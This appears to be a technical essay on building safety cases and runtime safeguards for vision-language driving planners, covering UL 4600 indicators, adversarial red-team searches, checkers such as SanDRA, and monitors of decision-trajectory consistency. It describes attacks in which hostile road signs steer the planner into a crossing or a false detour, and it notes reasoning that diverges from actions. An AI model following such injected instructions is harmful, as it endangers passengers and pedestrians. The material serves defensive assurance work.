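A safety case may contain a mistake that nobody notices before release, so UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators (SPIs). Koopman and Aaron Kane define these more narrowly in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Each SPI pairs a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to reopen that part of the argument. A measurement of how smoothly a car takes corners can be an SPI only if a safety claim depends on it.

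An SPI reading within its threshold does not prove the claim, as Ratiu and colleagues point out. For example, if a developer claims that the car rarely brakes without cause, the SPI might count only unneeded braking harder than 4 metres per second squared. A car that often brakes without cause at 3 metres per second squared would violate the claim without affecting the SPI.

A lagging SPI counts events such as collisions, while a leading SPI measures something that tends to come before them, such as late detection of stop signs. UL 4600 does not accept a safety case that relies on lagging SPIs alone, because a count of rare events may not show whether the fleet is within its risk budget. Koopman and Kane give the example of a budget that allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million km. A single incident does not show that the fleet has exceeded this rate.

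Suppose the fleet drives 100 million km a year. If incidents occur independently at exactly the budgeted rate, the chance of four or more in a year is 2%, so four would be a reasonable threshold. But a fleet with three times the budgeted rate would reach four incidents in only 35% of years. A leading SPI can reveal the problem much sooner because the events it counts are more common, provided they do predict incidents. UL 4600 highly recommends comparing these predictions with what happens later.

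The developer should act when a threshold is crossed. Ratiu and colleagues list several responses, including driving more slowly, closing certain areas to the fleet, grounding the fleet and changing the software. How quickly the developer must act depends on the fleet's size and the increase in risk.

### An argument about instructions

A developer might claim that, within its ODD, the planner acts only on instructions from authorised sources. This claim would be one part of a much larger safety case, and the developer would need to define "acts on" and "authorised" before anyone could test it.

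The planner acts on an instruction if the car would have driven differently without it. A team can check this by running the same scene with and without the instruction. The test has to allow for text that provides information without giving an order. For example, if a passenger asks to stop at the bakery, the planner should read the shop's sign to find it.

Who may instruct the car depends on what the instruction is about. Official signs, police officers and road workers may direct the car along the road. Passengers may choose the destination, ask for a gentler ride or ask to stop, within the limits set in the specification. Nobody else may instruct the car. Even an authorised instruction can be wrong, as with the forgotten detour sign at the one-way street. The wider safety case therefore also needs a claim that the car will not follow an official sign into oncoming traffic.

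The developer then needs a sub-claim for each of four cases: the instruction comes from a road authority, a passenger or someone else, or the planner cannot tell where it came from. The thresholds in the table are invented.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | SPI |
|---|---|---|
| The planner follows official signs and authorised people | Paired runs with and without the sign or flagger, covering the national sign catalogue and handwritten boards | Cars fail to follow at most 1 in 10,000 official signs |
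| The planner does not treat other text as an instruction | Paired runs with a lure, an advertisement and a blank board, plus a search for signs that work | Cars make at most 1 illegal manoeuvre near unofficial text per 10 million km |
| Passengers can change only what the specification allows | The same request in scenes where it is safe and scenes where it is not | A traffic violation follows within ten seconds of at most 1 in 100,000 requests |
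| If the source is unclear, the car falls back safely | Conflicting, damaged and unreadable signs, with each run continuing until the car has stopped or moved on | At most 1 in 100 stops for unclear signs blocks a live lane |

The evidence for all four sub-claims has to come from the same version of the planner, because a version that ignored all text would pass the tests with lures but fail those with road signs.

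Supporting several sub-claims at once also takes more testing than supporting each alone. If each of four sub-claims has 95% confidence, the developer can guarantee only 80% confidence that all four hold. To reach 95% for the whole fragment, each needs 98.75%. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000, that raises the number of failure-free trials needed for each sub-claim from about 3,000 to about 4,400.

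None of the SPIs should depend on the planner's judgement of which text is official, because an SPI that did would miss every case where the planner mistook a lure for a road sign. The developer could instead compare the car's behaviour with a map of official signs, and have people label a sample of camera clips. The map works for permanent signs, but it will often lack the temporary ones at roadworks, where instructions are most likely to conflict. The labelled clips would have to cover those signs, so roadworks should make up a much larger share of the sample than of ordinary driving.

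The argument by cases also omits text that arrives over a data connection rather than from a sign or a passenger. Some of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models receive navigation guidance this way, and a remote operator might send instructions too. Ratiu and colleagues list incomplete division into sub-claims as one way a safety case can fail. The developer could add a fifth sub-claim about messages from outside the car and support it with the cybersecurity analysis from ISO/SAE 21434.

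### Unknown training data and an opponent who chooses the test

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or its evidence. An important defeater for the sub-claim on official signs is that the developer may not know what was in the model's pretraining data.

Photographs of road signs are common on the internet, and a test image may already have been in the pretraining data. The planner could then do better on the test than on the road. Testing with new photographs reduces this problem, but it doesn't show what else the model has learned. A model pretrained on images and text from many countries may have picked up rules that don't apply where the car drives. Turning right at a red light is legal in most of the United States but generally not in Europe. UL 4600 specifically includes the effects of incomplete or biased training data, so the developer has to address the issue even if another company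 collected the data. It can run more tests on the likely confusions or choose a supplier that will document the data.

The sub-claim on other text faces a more serious defeater, because an attacker will look for signs unlike those in the test set. Even if the planner ignores 3,000 representative boards, this does not show that it would ignore an attacker's sign, and testing more boards of the same kind would only make the estimate more precise.

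A deliberate search for failures would be better evidence. The developer could give a skilled team the model's weights and four weeks to find a sign that makes the car enter a one-way street against the traffic. If the team finds nothing, the developer can claim that a team of that skill, with access to the weights, found no such sign in four weeks. This claim is weaker than "the planner does not treat other text as an instruction", and it becomes less convincing as search methods improve, but the test supports it.

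Even after a good search, the argument still depends on not having found problems. Feakins and colleagues consider this insufficient in general. They argue that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests such as bird strikes are only part of the case. For the sub-claim on other text, the corresponding evidence would be a design feature that stops unofficial words from affecting the steering. A planner that processes images and instructions in the same network has no such feature unless the developer adds one around the network.

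An attacker can also exploit the fallback. In UL's snow example, stopping in the lane is acceptable partly because it happens rarely. That argument fails here if the car stops for every unclear sign, because anyone could block a street by holding up a confusing cardboard sign whenever a car approaches. The developer has to show that the fallback is safe even when it is used often, for instance because the car can pull over or continue slowly along a route it has already checked.

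### Explanations, updates and late warnings

The planner's written reasoning is weak evidence for the sub-claim on other text, because it may not match the planner's trajectory. Even if a developer logged 10,000 statements that a board was an advertisement and could be ignored, the boards might still have affected the trajectories. An SPI that counted suspicious explanations would have the same weakness. Paired runs avoid it by comparing what the car does.

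The planner's spoken replies to passengers are no more reliable, so the SPI for passengers' requests counts traffic violations instead.

A model update can undermine all four sub-claims at once. UL 4600 requires developers to address the risks of updates and to record which version of the software produced each set of SPI data. The version records prevent them from mixing results from different planners, but leave them with little evidence for the updated planner.

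Could the developer keep most of the old evidence by checking that little has changed? Suppose that earlier tests support a failure rate of at most 0.1%. After an update, the team replays 300 of the test scenes, chosen at random, and gets the same result every time. At 95% confidence, up to 1% of results could still have changed. The new failure rate is limited by

$$p_{\text{new}}\le p_{\text{old}}+p_{\text{changed}},$$

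so the developer can now support only 1.1%, which is eleven times the original figure. To get the share of changed results down to 0.1%, the team would have to replay about 3,000 scenes. It might as well repeat the original test, which takes the same number of runs and gives a limit of 0.1% instead of 0.2%.

Modular systems can avoid full retesting because a change to the parking software should not affect how the car reads signs. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, recommend software that automatically traces each change to the claims it affects. For a planner built as a single network, such a tool would probably flag all four sub-claims as affected after every retraining, which would be correct but would save no testing.

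SPIs can also trigger a response too late when someone attacks the fleet. In the junction example, 417 cars passed each hour and half of them obeyed the hostile sign, causing about 3.5 errors a minute. If cars send their data once an hour, about 200 could make the error before the developer learns of it. If they report immediately and the threshold is three errors at the same place, the SPI reaches its threshold in less than a minute on average, but three cars have already turned into oncoming traffic. Ratiu and colleagues raise the same doubt about SPIs in general, since the warning or the response may come too late to prevent losses.

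Proposed indicators called meta-SPIs would check whether the ordinary safety performance indicators (SPIs) work. One detects losses that occur without a warning from any lower-level SPI. This would show a developer that its SPIs had missed a type of hostile sign, but only after someone had been hurt.

An SPI that does not depend on an attack occurring would be more useful. The developer could have a team search for working attack signs every month and record how long it takes to find one. If the time falls below a set number of days, the sub-claim on other text fails before anyone puts up a sign. This measure fits Koopman and Kane's definition, which includes measurements made during development. Its main weakness is that the team may be less capable than the attackers, so the developer should change the people and methods regularly.

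### What existing frameworks offer

Developers can start from Wagner and Carlan's framework, which provides the upper levels of a safety case. The framework comes from Edge Case Research, a company that worked on UL 4600, and the first nine levels of its argument are public. The argument has three parts: the organisation manages safety well, the engineers built the system rigorously, and the company deals with hazards that appear in operation.

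The framework supports releasing a car before the company has enough collision data to prove it safe, if there is good reason to expect low risk and the company keeps checking after release. Wagner and Carlan warn against setting low initial goals on the assumption that later updates will fix the problems. This warning applies to planners that companies can retrain every few weeks.

This general structure would fit a vision-language planner unchanged, but it helps little with the sub-claim on other text. The 2024 version did not yet cover security. It also uses fault trees to calculate how often combinations of causes lead to a hazard, and a developer has no reliable rate to enter for hostile signs.

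AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems, applies to a single component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates it on a traffic-sign detector, so the method comes close to the first sub-claim. Each of its six stages has a template for the matching part of the argument. The right-hand column shows how far each stage would work for a pretrained planner.

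| AMLAS stage | For a sign detector | For a vision-language planner |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Define the detector's role and the hazards it could contribute to | Possible, but the role covers most of the driving task |
| Requirements | Turn vehicle requirements into requirements for the detector | Requirements have to refer to trajectories |
| Data | Specify the training, validation and test data | Possible for the developer's own data, rarely for the supplier's |
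| Learning | Justify how the team trained the model | Possible for later training, rarely for pretraining |
| Verification | Test on inputs that were not in the training data | The developer may not know which inputs those are |
| Deployment | Show that the detector still meets the vehicle requirements in the car | Largely the same |

Paterson and colleagues say they focus mainly on traditional machine learning, not generative models such as large language models. The method is still valuable for a vision-language planner because it shows where evidence is missing. It would also suit a separate sign detector installed to check the planner.

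A third approach, set out in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), starts from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. This approach is a better starting point for the sub-claim on passengers, which depends on the microphone, the planner, the car's replies and what people believe about them. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) uses the BIG argument to examine general-purpose AI in safety-critical systems. It finds that the complex way companies develop such models can go beyond what established assurance methods were designed for, since those methods depend on a specific context of use.

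A safety case for a vision-language planner is difficult partly because it needs two kinds of assessment, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) distinguish in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Traditional safety engineers assess a system in the conditions where people will use it, such as a car on certain roads at certain speeds. Those who work on the safety of large general models usually assess the model itself, for example whether it explains how to make bombs. Neither assessment can replace the other, since a supplier may have tested its model thoroughly for harmful answers without ever showing it a misleading detour sign.

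Some uncertainty will remain whichever framework a developer uses. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse its causes and propose extensions to conventional methods. They conclude that these extensions, if combined, may partly reduce the gaps between AI-based systems and conventional safety-critical ones. Koopman (2025), in *What’s Missing From Computer-Based System Safety?*, asks whether the definition of a safety case is itself broken, because it refers to "a given operating environment" and real environments change and contain surprises. The planner's developer should therefore state which parts of the environment it has not defined, such as the wording of handwritten boards, and explain how the car stays safe when it encounters them.

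### Can a weak argument look complete?

Autonomous-driving companies already use UL 4600. According to ULSE, which publishes the standard, Gatik, which delivers goods for Walmart and Kroger, calls it the ideal foundation for its safety-case framework. Gatik's main reasons are that the standard is meant for driverless operation and does not require any particular technology.

Aurora adapted UL 4600 to its own framework of five principles: its vehicles should drive proficiently, fail safely, keep improving, and withstand misuse and unavoidable events, and the company should be trustworthy. Aurora derives a separate safety case for each type of vehicle and operation. The ordinary detour sign would probably fall under proficient driving, and the hostile copy under misuse and cybersecurity. The framework allows Aurora to connect the two, but someone still has to notice that they concern the same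 weakness.

Gatik's argument for flexibility is strong. If UL 4600 had required every car to produce a list of objects, a vision-language planner could not have met the standard, however well it drove. None of the four sub-claims in the worked example refers to neural networks, so a developer could also use the same sub-claims for a modular car and compare the evidence for the two designs.

The same flexibility can hide a poor argument. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely confirms what the company had already decided. The table of sub-claims could easily become such a case. Every row has evidence and an SPI, so an assessor who checked only completeness and traceability might approve it, even if the test of other text consisted of 3,000 harmless advertisements. This is more likely because there is no pass mark and the developer also chooses the thresholds.

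Feakins and colleagues discuss a similar criticism by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Their reply describes good practice convincingly, but it doesn't show that companies under pressure to release a product will follow it.

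Beuse and Lieu of Aurora warn that making safety cases compulsory could turn them into a box-ticking exercise. Aurora has an interest in avoiding such a rule, and regulators in China and at the United Nations have since chosen to rely on safety cases. Their other proposal, that every company should publish its safety case, would do more to expose weak arguments. A developer could publish the sub-claims, test methods and results without revealing any sign that had misled the planner. Outside researchers could check whether the search for such signs had been serious.

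The committee responsible for UL 4600 may add another aid, an annex with an example safety case. It was due to discuss the annex with other proposed changes at a meeting in April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. An example would help developers who have never written a safety case, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument for the wrong system can be dangerous. The annex would be more useful if it also included a claim that looks well supported but fails, with the evidence that defeated it.

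## Can safeguards around the model restore what the standards assume?

Any guarantee that a stranger's words won't affect the steering has to come from safeguards around the planner's network. A developer would choose these under Clause 8 of ISO 21448, which covers four kinds of remedy: modifying the system, restricting the function, handing over authority and addressing foreseeable misuse. The standard's predecessor, now withdrawn, gave examples (ISO, 2019). The table pairs one example of each remedy with a possible counterpart for a vision-language planner.

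| Remedy | Example from 2019 | Counterpart for the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Modify the system | Add a different type of sensor | Add a separate checker that can reject the planner's trajectory |
| Restrict the function | Reduce lane keeping when the car cannot clearly detect the lane | Let unconfirmed text slow the car but not change its route |
| Hand over authority | Ask the driver to take over when a snowstorm blinds every sensor | Switch to a fallback plan or ask a remote operator |
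| Address misuse | Warn a driver who lets go of the steering wheel | Allow passengers' requests to trigger only a fixed set of responses |

Handing over authority is the hardest safeguard to apply to a Level 4 car, because the car has no driver to take over. A remote operator could approve an unusual route, but ISO includes remote assistance in the scope of SOTIF when it can lead to hazards. The developer would therefore have to analyse the operator's mistakes too.

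The 2019 list of system modifications also includes making components easier to verify. Retraining may improve a planner without making it easier to verify. Adding a checker doesn't make the planner easier to verify either, but engineers can test the checker as a separate component.

### A checker with a veto

Most checkers of this kind follow the Simplex architecture, in which a high-performance controller runs the system until a safety threat arises, and then a verified baseline controller takes over (*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, 2026). *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. The planner can propose any trajectory, but a monitor decides whether the car follows it.

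In a car, one cycle could work as follows:

1. The planner proposes a trajectory.
2. The checker works out which space is occupied, using its own sensor processing.
3. It tests the trajectory for collisions, road edges and selected traffic rules.
4. If the trajectory passes, the car follows it. Otherwise the car follows a fallback plan that the checker has already verified.

The fallback has to be ready before a veto, because a safe stop may no longer be possible if the car only starts planning one afterward.

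*ROSE-Drive* (2026) includes a filter of this type. It compares the planned motion with tracked objects and the space lidar shows to be occupied, and it tracks duties such as stopping at a signal. Its braking and speed limits override the model's planned speed.

A checker turns the planner's single-point insufficiencies into multiple-point ones, because the planner and the checker both have to fail:

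$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{planner errs})\cdot P(\text{checker misses}\mid\text{planner errs}).$$

This helps because hostile signs have no stable rate. If the checker misses one dangerous trajectory in 1,000, only five of the 5,000 daily errors in the earlier junction example get past it. Even if a sign fooled all 10,000 cars, only ten errors would. The developer can then state an upper limit for collisions that holds for any wording on a sign, without knowing how many attackers there are or how good their signs are.

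The limit holds only if the sign cannot affect the checker. If the checker used the planner's description of the scene, the words on the sign could mislead both. An attacker might also choose a place where the checker performs badly, such as a crossing hidden by a parked van, so the developer has to measure the checker's miss rate in such places as well as on average.

For this reason, designers normally prohibit safety monitors from using machine learning outputs. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) point out that this restriction holds back the whole system because verifiable monitors have limited performance. They derive conditions under which a monitor can use machine learning outputs without losing its formal guarantees.

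### How SanDRA tests a decision made in language

*SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) describes a system, SanDRA, that applies a formal checker to a language model's output. SanDRA gives the model a written description of the scene and asks for three pairs of actions, ranked from best to worst. Each pair combines one of four speed actions (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with one of three lane actions (stay, move left or move right).

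SanDRA translates each pair into a logical formula. "Accelerate and stay in the lane" becomes

$$\varphi=\mathbf{G}(a>0.2)\wedge\mathbf{G}(\text{in current lane}),$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step" and $a$ is the acceleration in metres per second squared. The system can add traffic rules to the formula in the same way. It then computes the reachable set, which contains every state the car could be in at step $k$:

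$$\mathcal{R}_k(\varphi)=\{x_k:\ x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\ \ x_i\notin\mathcal{F}_i\ \text{for all}\ i\le k,\ \text{and the path satisfies}\ \varphi\}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the car's state, $u_i$ its acceleration or steering input, and $f$ the equations of motion. $\mathcal{F}_i$ contains the forbidden states, in which the car would overlap space that another road user might occupy. If the reachable set is empty at any step up to the planning horizon, the car cannot carry out the action safely, and SanDRA tries the next pair.

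For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a crossing that begins 15 metres ahead and has people on it. The car can brake or accelerate at up to 6 metres per second squared, the limit in Lin and colleagues' tests. If the crossing were empty, the car's front could be anywhere from 8.3 to 32 metres ahead after two seconds. With people there, it must stay short of 15 metres. A car that accelerates even slightly would be at least 20.4 metres ahead by then, so no permitted position is left and SanDRA rejects "accelerate". "Stop" passes because positions between 8.3 and 15 metres remain.

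Computing the exact set is generally infeasible, so SanDRA uses a slightly larger one. If this larger set is empty, the action is definitely impossible, but a nonempty set may contain only states that no real path reaches. The car therefore needs a specific trajectory within the set, and SanDRA computes a fail-safe plan in parallel.

The result also depends on how SanDRA predicts other traffic. It can use each vehicle's most likely path, or it can block all the space the vehicle might reach (set-based prediction). The blocked space grows quickly. With the assumed maximum acceleration of 12 metres per second squared, and ignoring limits on speed, another car could be 15 metres ahead of or behind its expected position after 1.6 seconds, and 54 metres after 3 seconds. In the driving simulations, the set-based version used a horizon of only 1.6 seconds.

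In one test at a junction in Germany, the user's command was "drive faster". GPT-4o's first choice was to accelerate and move into the right lane. The reachable set for this maneuver became empty after 2.4 seconds because the vehicle ahead blocked all of it. The second choice, keeping the speed and moving right, failed too. The third, slowing down in the current lane, was collision-free even with set-based prediction. But the car was already going too fast to keep a legal distance without braking abruptly, so when Lin and colleagues added the traffic rules, SanDRA rejected the third choice too and used its fail-safe plan to stop.

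### What the experiments showed

Lin and colleagues compared four versions of SanDRA against DiLu, another driving system based on a language model, on a simulated highway. Each system drove 30 times in each of three traffic settings. The distances in the table cover only collision-free runs in the least crowded setting.

| System | Runs without a collision | Steps using the fail-safe action | Distance |
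|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 67 of 90 | None available | 116.5 m |
| SanDRA, likely paths | 72 of 90 | 6.5–7.3% | 114.4 m |
| SanDRA, likely paths and traffic rules | 89 of 90 | 25.0–26.1% | 84.4 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction | 90 of 90 | 3.8–7.9% | 113.6 m |
| SanDRA, set-based prediction and traffic rules | 90 of 90 | 25.8–26.9% | 85.6 m |

In light traffic, the set-based version without traffic rules avoided collisions while covering only 2% less distance than DiLu. Adding the rules cut its distance by a quarter and triggered the fail-safe action, emergency braking, in about a quarter of all steps. The effect of the rules is probably smaller in ordinary traffic, because most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle ahead, and it spent the first few steps restoring the gap.

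The evidence is much weaker for a checker that relies on likely paths. In the least crowded setting, it had five collisions in 30 runs, compared with two for DiLu. The difference could be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that the checker helped there.

Each run lasted six seconds, so 90 runs amount to nine minutes of driving. The case for SanDRA therefore rests mostly on the proof, which assumes that the system knows where other road users are and that their behavior stays within certain limits. The simulator supplied exact positions, and Lin and colleagues leave camera images to future work. If a real car's sensors missed a pedestrian, the system would not add the forbidden states needed to avoid that pedestrian.

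The checker thus restores the list of objects that an end-to-end planner lacks. A team can test this list separately, as expected under Clause 10, against requirements such as a maximum probability of missing a pedestrian at 30 metres. The list can also be simpler than one for a modular planner, since a collision check depends on which space is occupied but often not on what occupies it.

Checking took 0.033 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took 5.56 seconds to choose its actions and a small model running locally took 0.67 seconds. A check of this length would add about a third to Alpamayo-R1's planning time.

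### How NVIDIA and Waymo divide the work

NVIDIA's driving software, DRIVE AV, runs two stacks. According to NVIDIA, a safety-certified stack handles perception and planning conventionally, while Alpamayo runs on an end-to-end stack meant for complex situations. A diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system for autonomous vehicles, shows the control system receiving either a validated end-to-end plan or a fallback plan.

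Halos also provides what NVIDIA describes as deterministic, rule-based guardrails, including automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Engineers can analyse such functions much more easily than a neural network. But emergency braking acts only when a collision is close, and a warning is of little use in a Level 4 car with nobody to respond.

This division fits SOTIF well because the conventional stack has the interfaces the standard assumes. The public description of DRIVE AV doesn't give the rule for choosing between the two plans or report how often the fallback takes over. An outside assessor would need both to judge how much safety the checker adds.

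Waymo gives its vision-language model less authority to begin with. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes such models as too slow for real-time control and lacking in spatial awareness. Waymo's own model, trained with Google's Gemini, only gives "hints" to the rest of the system, for instance about a police officer's hand signals.

Waymo also has a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Unlike NVIDIA's guardrails, this layer uses AI. It may be able to judge unusual situations better than fixed rules can, but the developer has to show that a second learned system is reliable and doesn't fail in the same situations as the first. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that even the best models still hallucinate (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*,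 2026). That is a good reason to have a checker, but the same concern applies to a checker that uses AI.

### Limiting what language can change

A developer can also limit the influence of language before the planner produces a trajectory. SanDRA's language model can choose only among 12 action pairs, however a passenger phrases a request. The developer can't test every possible sentence but can check all 12 pairs in a given scene. Lin and colleagues found that checking all 12 took less time than querying the language model. Alpamayo's planners output continuous trajectories, so they would need an extra step to limit the influence of language in this way.

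Passenger requests would trigger a fixed set of responses that the specification already allows, such as driving more gently or stopping at the next safe place. Any other request would have no effect on the car's motion. This is more predictable than training a model to refuse dangerous requests, although the car could still misinterpret an unusual but urgent request to stop.

Signs need a different rule because the planner has to respond to some that nobody anticipated. A map can confirm permanent signs and, if the road authority reports them, planned closures. Waymo treats its maps as an input alongside the sensors, which lets the car focus on what is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. If the developer treated the map as final, the car would ignore both the detour and the stop sign.

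A sensible compromise is to require more confirmation for signs that give the car more freedom. The car could slow down for "Road closed" without any confirmation, but change its route for "Turn left here" only if a second source agreed, such as the road authority's data, a recognisable line of cones or a remote operator. This rule does not depend on the model's interpretation of why the sign was written, unlike the defence in which a model judges whether text is helpful. It does depend on the second source being hard to fake, which is a weakness of cones because an attacker can buy them.

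The third measure is to train the planner so that its stated decision determines its trajectory. *Commit2Drive* (Zhang, Shum and Breckon, 2026) limits the decision to one of four actions (stopping, slowing down, keeping speed or accelerating), together with a target such as a final speed. A fixed rule determines which action a trajectory represents. A trajectory counts as stopping if the planned speed after three seconds is below 0.5 metres per second. It counts as slowing down or accelerating if the speed changes by more than 1 metre per second, and otherwise as keeping speed.

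Ordinary training data contain only one trajectory per scene, so a planner can learn to reproduce it without using the decision. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the planner on several versions of each scene. They kept the human-like expert's path but changed its timing to fit each safe and legal decision. The same images then had several correct trajectories, and only the decision determined which one applied.

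In an earlier planner, MindDrive, the stated decision contradicted the trajectory in 83.5% of frames. Commit2Drive reduced this to 1.8% on ten simulated routes. When Zhang and colleagues forced Commit2Drive's decision to a different value, the trajectory followed it in at least 99% of frames, compared with 27% to 30% for MindDrive. Commit2Drive uses extra versions of each scene, and without them the mismatch between decision and trajectory rose to 25%.

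This is a large improvement, but the training does not guarantee that the two agree. The car's actual motion still differed from the stated decision in 52.4% of frames, because the planner kept replanning before the car had completed the previous plan. The decisions also cover only speed, so they cannot reveal a wrong turn.

A monitor could catch the remaining mismatches. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) presents one that checks during driving whether a trajectory matches the model's own description of the manoeuvre. Such a monitor would reject most of MindDrive's plans, making it useless there, but it becomes practical at a mismatch rate of 1.8%. However, neither the training nor the monitor protects against a hostile sign. If a planner reads "proceed" on such a sign, states that it will accelerate and then accelerates, its decision and trajectory agree.

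### An occupied crossing and a false detour

Suppose someone holds up a sign saying "proceed" while people are on a crossing, and the planner follows it. In the earlier example, the reachable set for accelerating is empty within 1.5 seconds, so the checker rejects the plan and the car stops. The checker only has to detect the people; it doesn't have to read the sign or determine why the planner made the mistake.

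Suppose a false detour sign directs the car onto an empty private road, where someone is waiting to rob the passenger. The car turns in at a moderate speed. Nothing is in the way, the surface is drivable, and the turn may not break any traffic rule. The rules in SanDRA's tests covered following distance, abrupt braking and speed. The car could obey all three, so every plan up to the robbery would pass.

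A longer planning horizon would not solve this, because the danger is not a collision. The checker proves only that each step is safe in a narrow sense, not that the destination is acceptable. The table lists the checks that could catch each sign.

| Check | "Proceed" at an occupied crossing | False detour onto a private road |
|---|---|---|
| Collision check | Rejects the plan | Accepts it |
| Traffic rules | Reject it if they include giving way to pedestrians | May accept it |
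| Stated decision matches trajectory | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Comparison with the planned route | Accepts it, as the car stays on its route | Rejects it |
| Map of permitted roads | Accepts it | Rejects it if the map marks the road as private |

Some researchers have begun to check the route too. The monitor in *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) compares the planned trajectory with the current navigation command, so it would detect a left turn when the command was to go straight. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* checks whether a command still lets the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget.

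Both approaches could miss a false detour. Navigation systems usually calculate a new route when a car leaves the old one. If the car completed the first turn, the new command might be to continue along the private road, and the monitor would detect no conflict. The car should therefore keep the original route for comparison until an independent source has confirmed the change. A budget check might not catch a false detour that adds only 300 metres.

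A genuine detour would also conflict with the planned route, so a monitor that rejected every deviation would prevent the robbery but leave the car stuck at roadworks. The route check can flag a deviation for confirmation, but it cannot determine whether the sign is genuine.

### What the safeguards cost

A strict checker can reject the decisions that justified using a vision-language model. If a police officer waves the car through a red light, the model may recognize the gesture, but a checker that never lets the car pass a red light will keep it stopped. If the model can override that rule, someone dressed as an officer can also wave the car through.

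The developer could let the model relax some traffic rules at low speed while the collision check stays in force. At 10 km/h, a car that reacts in 0.4 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops in less than 2 metres. This limits the harm from a mistaken exception while still allowing exceptions. It wouldn't help with the false detour, which is just as dangerous to the passenger at low speed.

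Ignoring unusual signs creates another hazard. A handwritten "bridge out" sign may be the only warning of a collapse that happened ten minutes ago, because the map still shows the bridge and a sensor may not detect the missing roadway until the car is close. This is the main reason to let unconfirmed text slow the car, even though it also lets anyone slow the car by writing a fake sign.

False vetoes are also a SOTIF risk. ISO's 2019 text gives the example of a structure that always causes excessive emergency braking. Suppose a checker assesses ten plans a second and wrongly triggers hard braking once per 100,000 plans. At 50 km/h, that is once every 139 km. To meet the earlier example's limit of one unnecessary hard braking event per 10 million km, it could make this mistake only once in about 7 billion plans. Not every veto has to cause hard braking, so a gentler fallback would make that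 limit much easier to meet.

SanDRA's results don't show how often braking by a checker is justified. One of its traffic rules prohibits abrupt braking without a reason, but Lin and colleagues count any fail-safe action as a valid reason. A driver behind the car may not consider the braking justified, and under ISO 21448 the developer would still have to analyse the risk of a rear-end collision.

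Stops also affect other traffic. If a car stops for three minutes in a lane that carries 417 vehicles an hour, about 21 will be waiting behind it, possibly including an ambulance. As with refused requests, the developer needs a separate acceptance criterion for these stops, and must meet both this criterion and the one for dangerous plans with the same checker settings. Otherwise a team could improve the collision figures by making the car stop more often.
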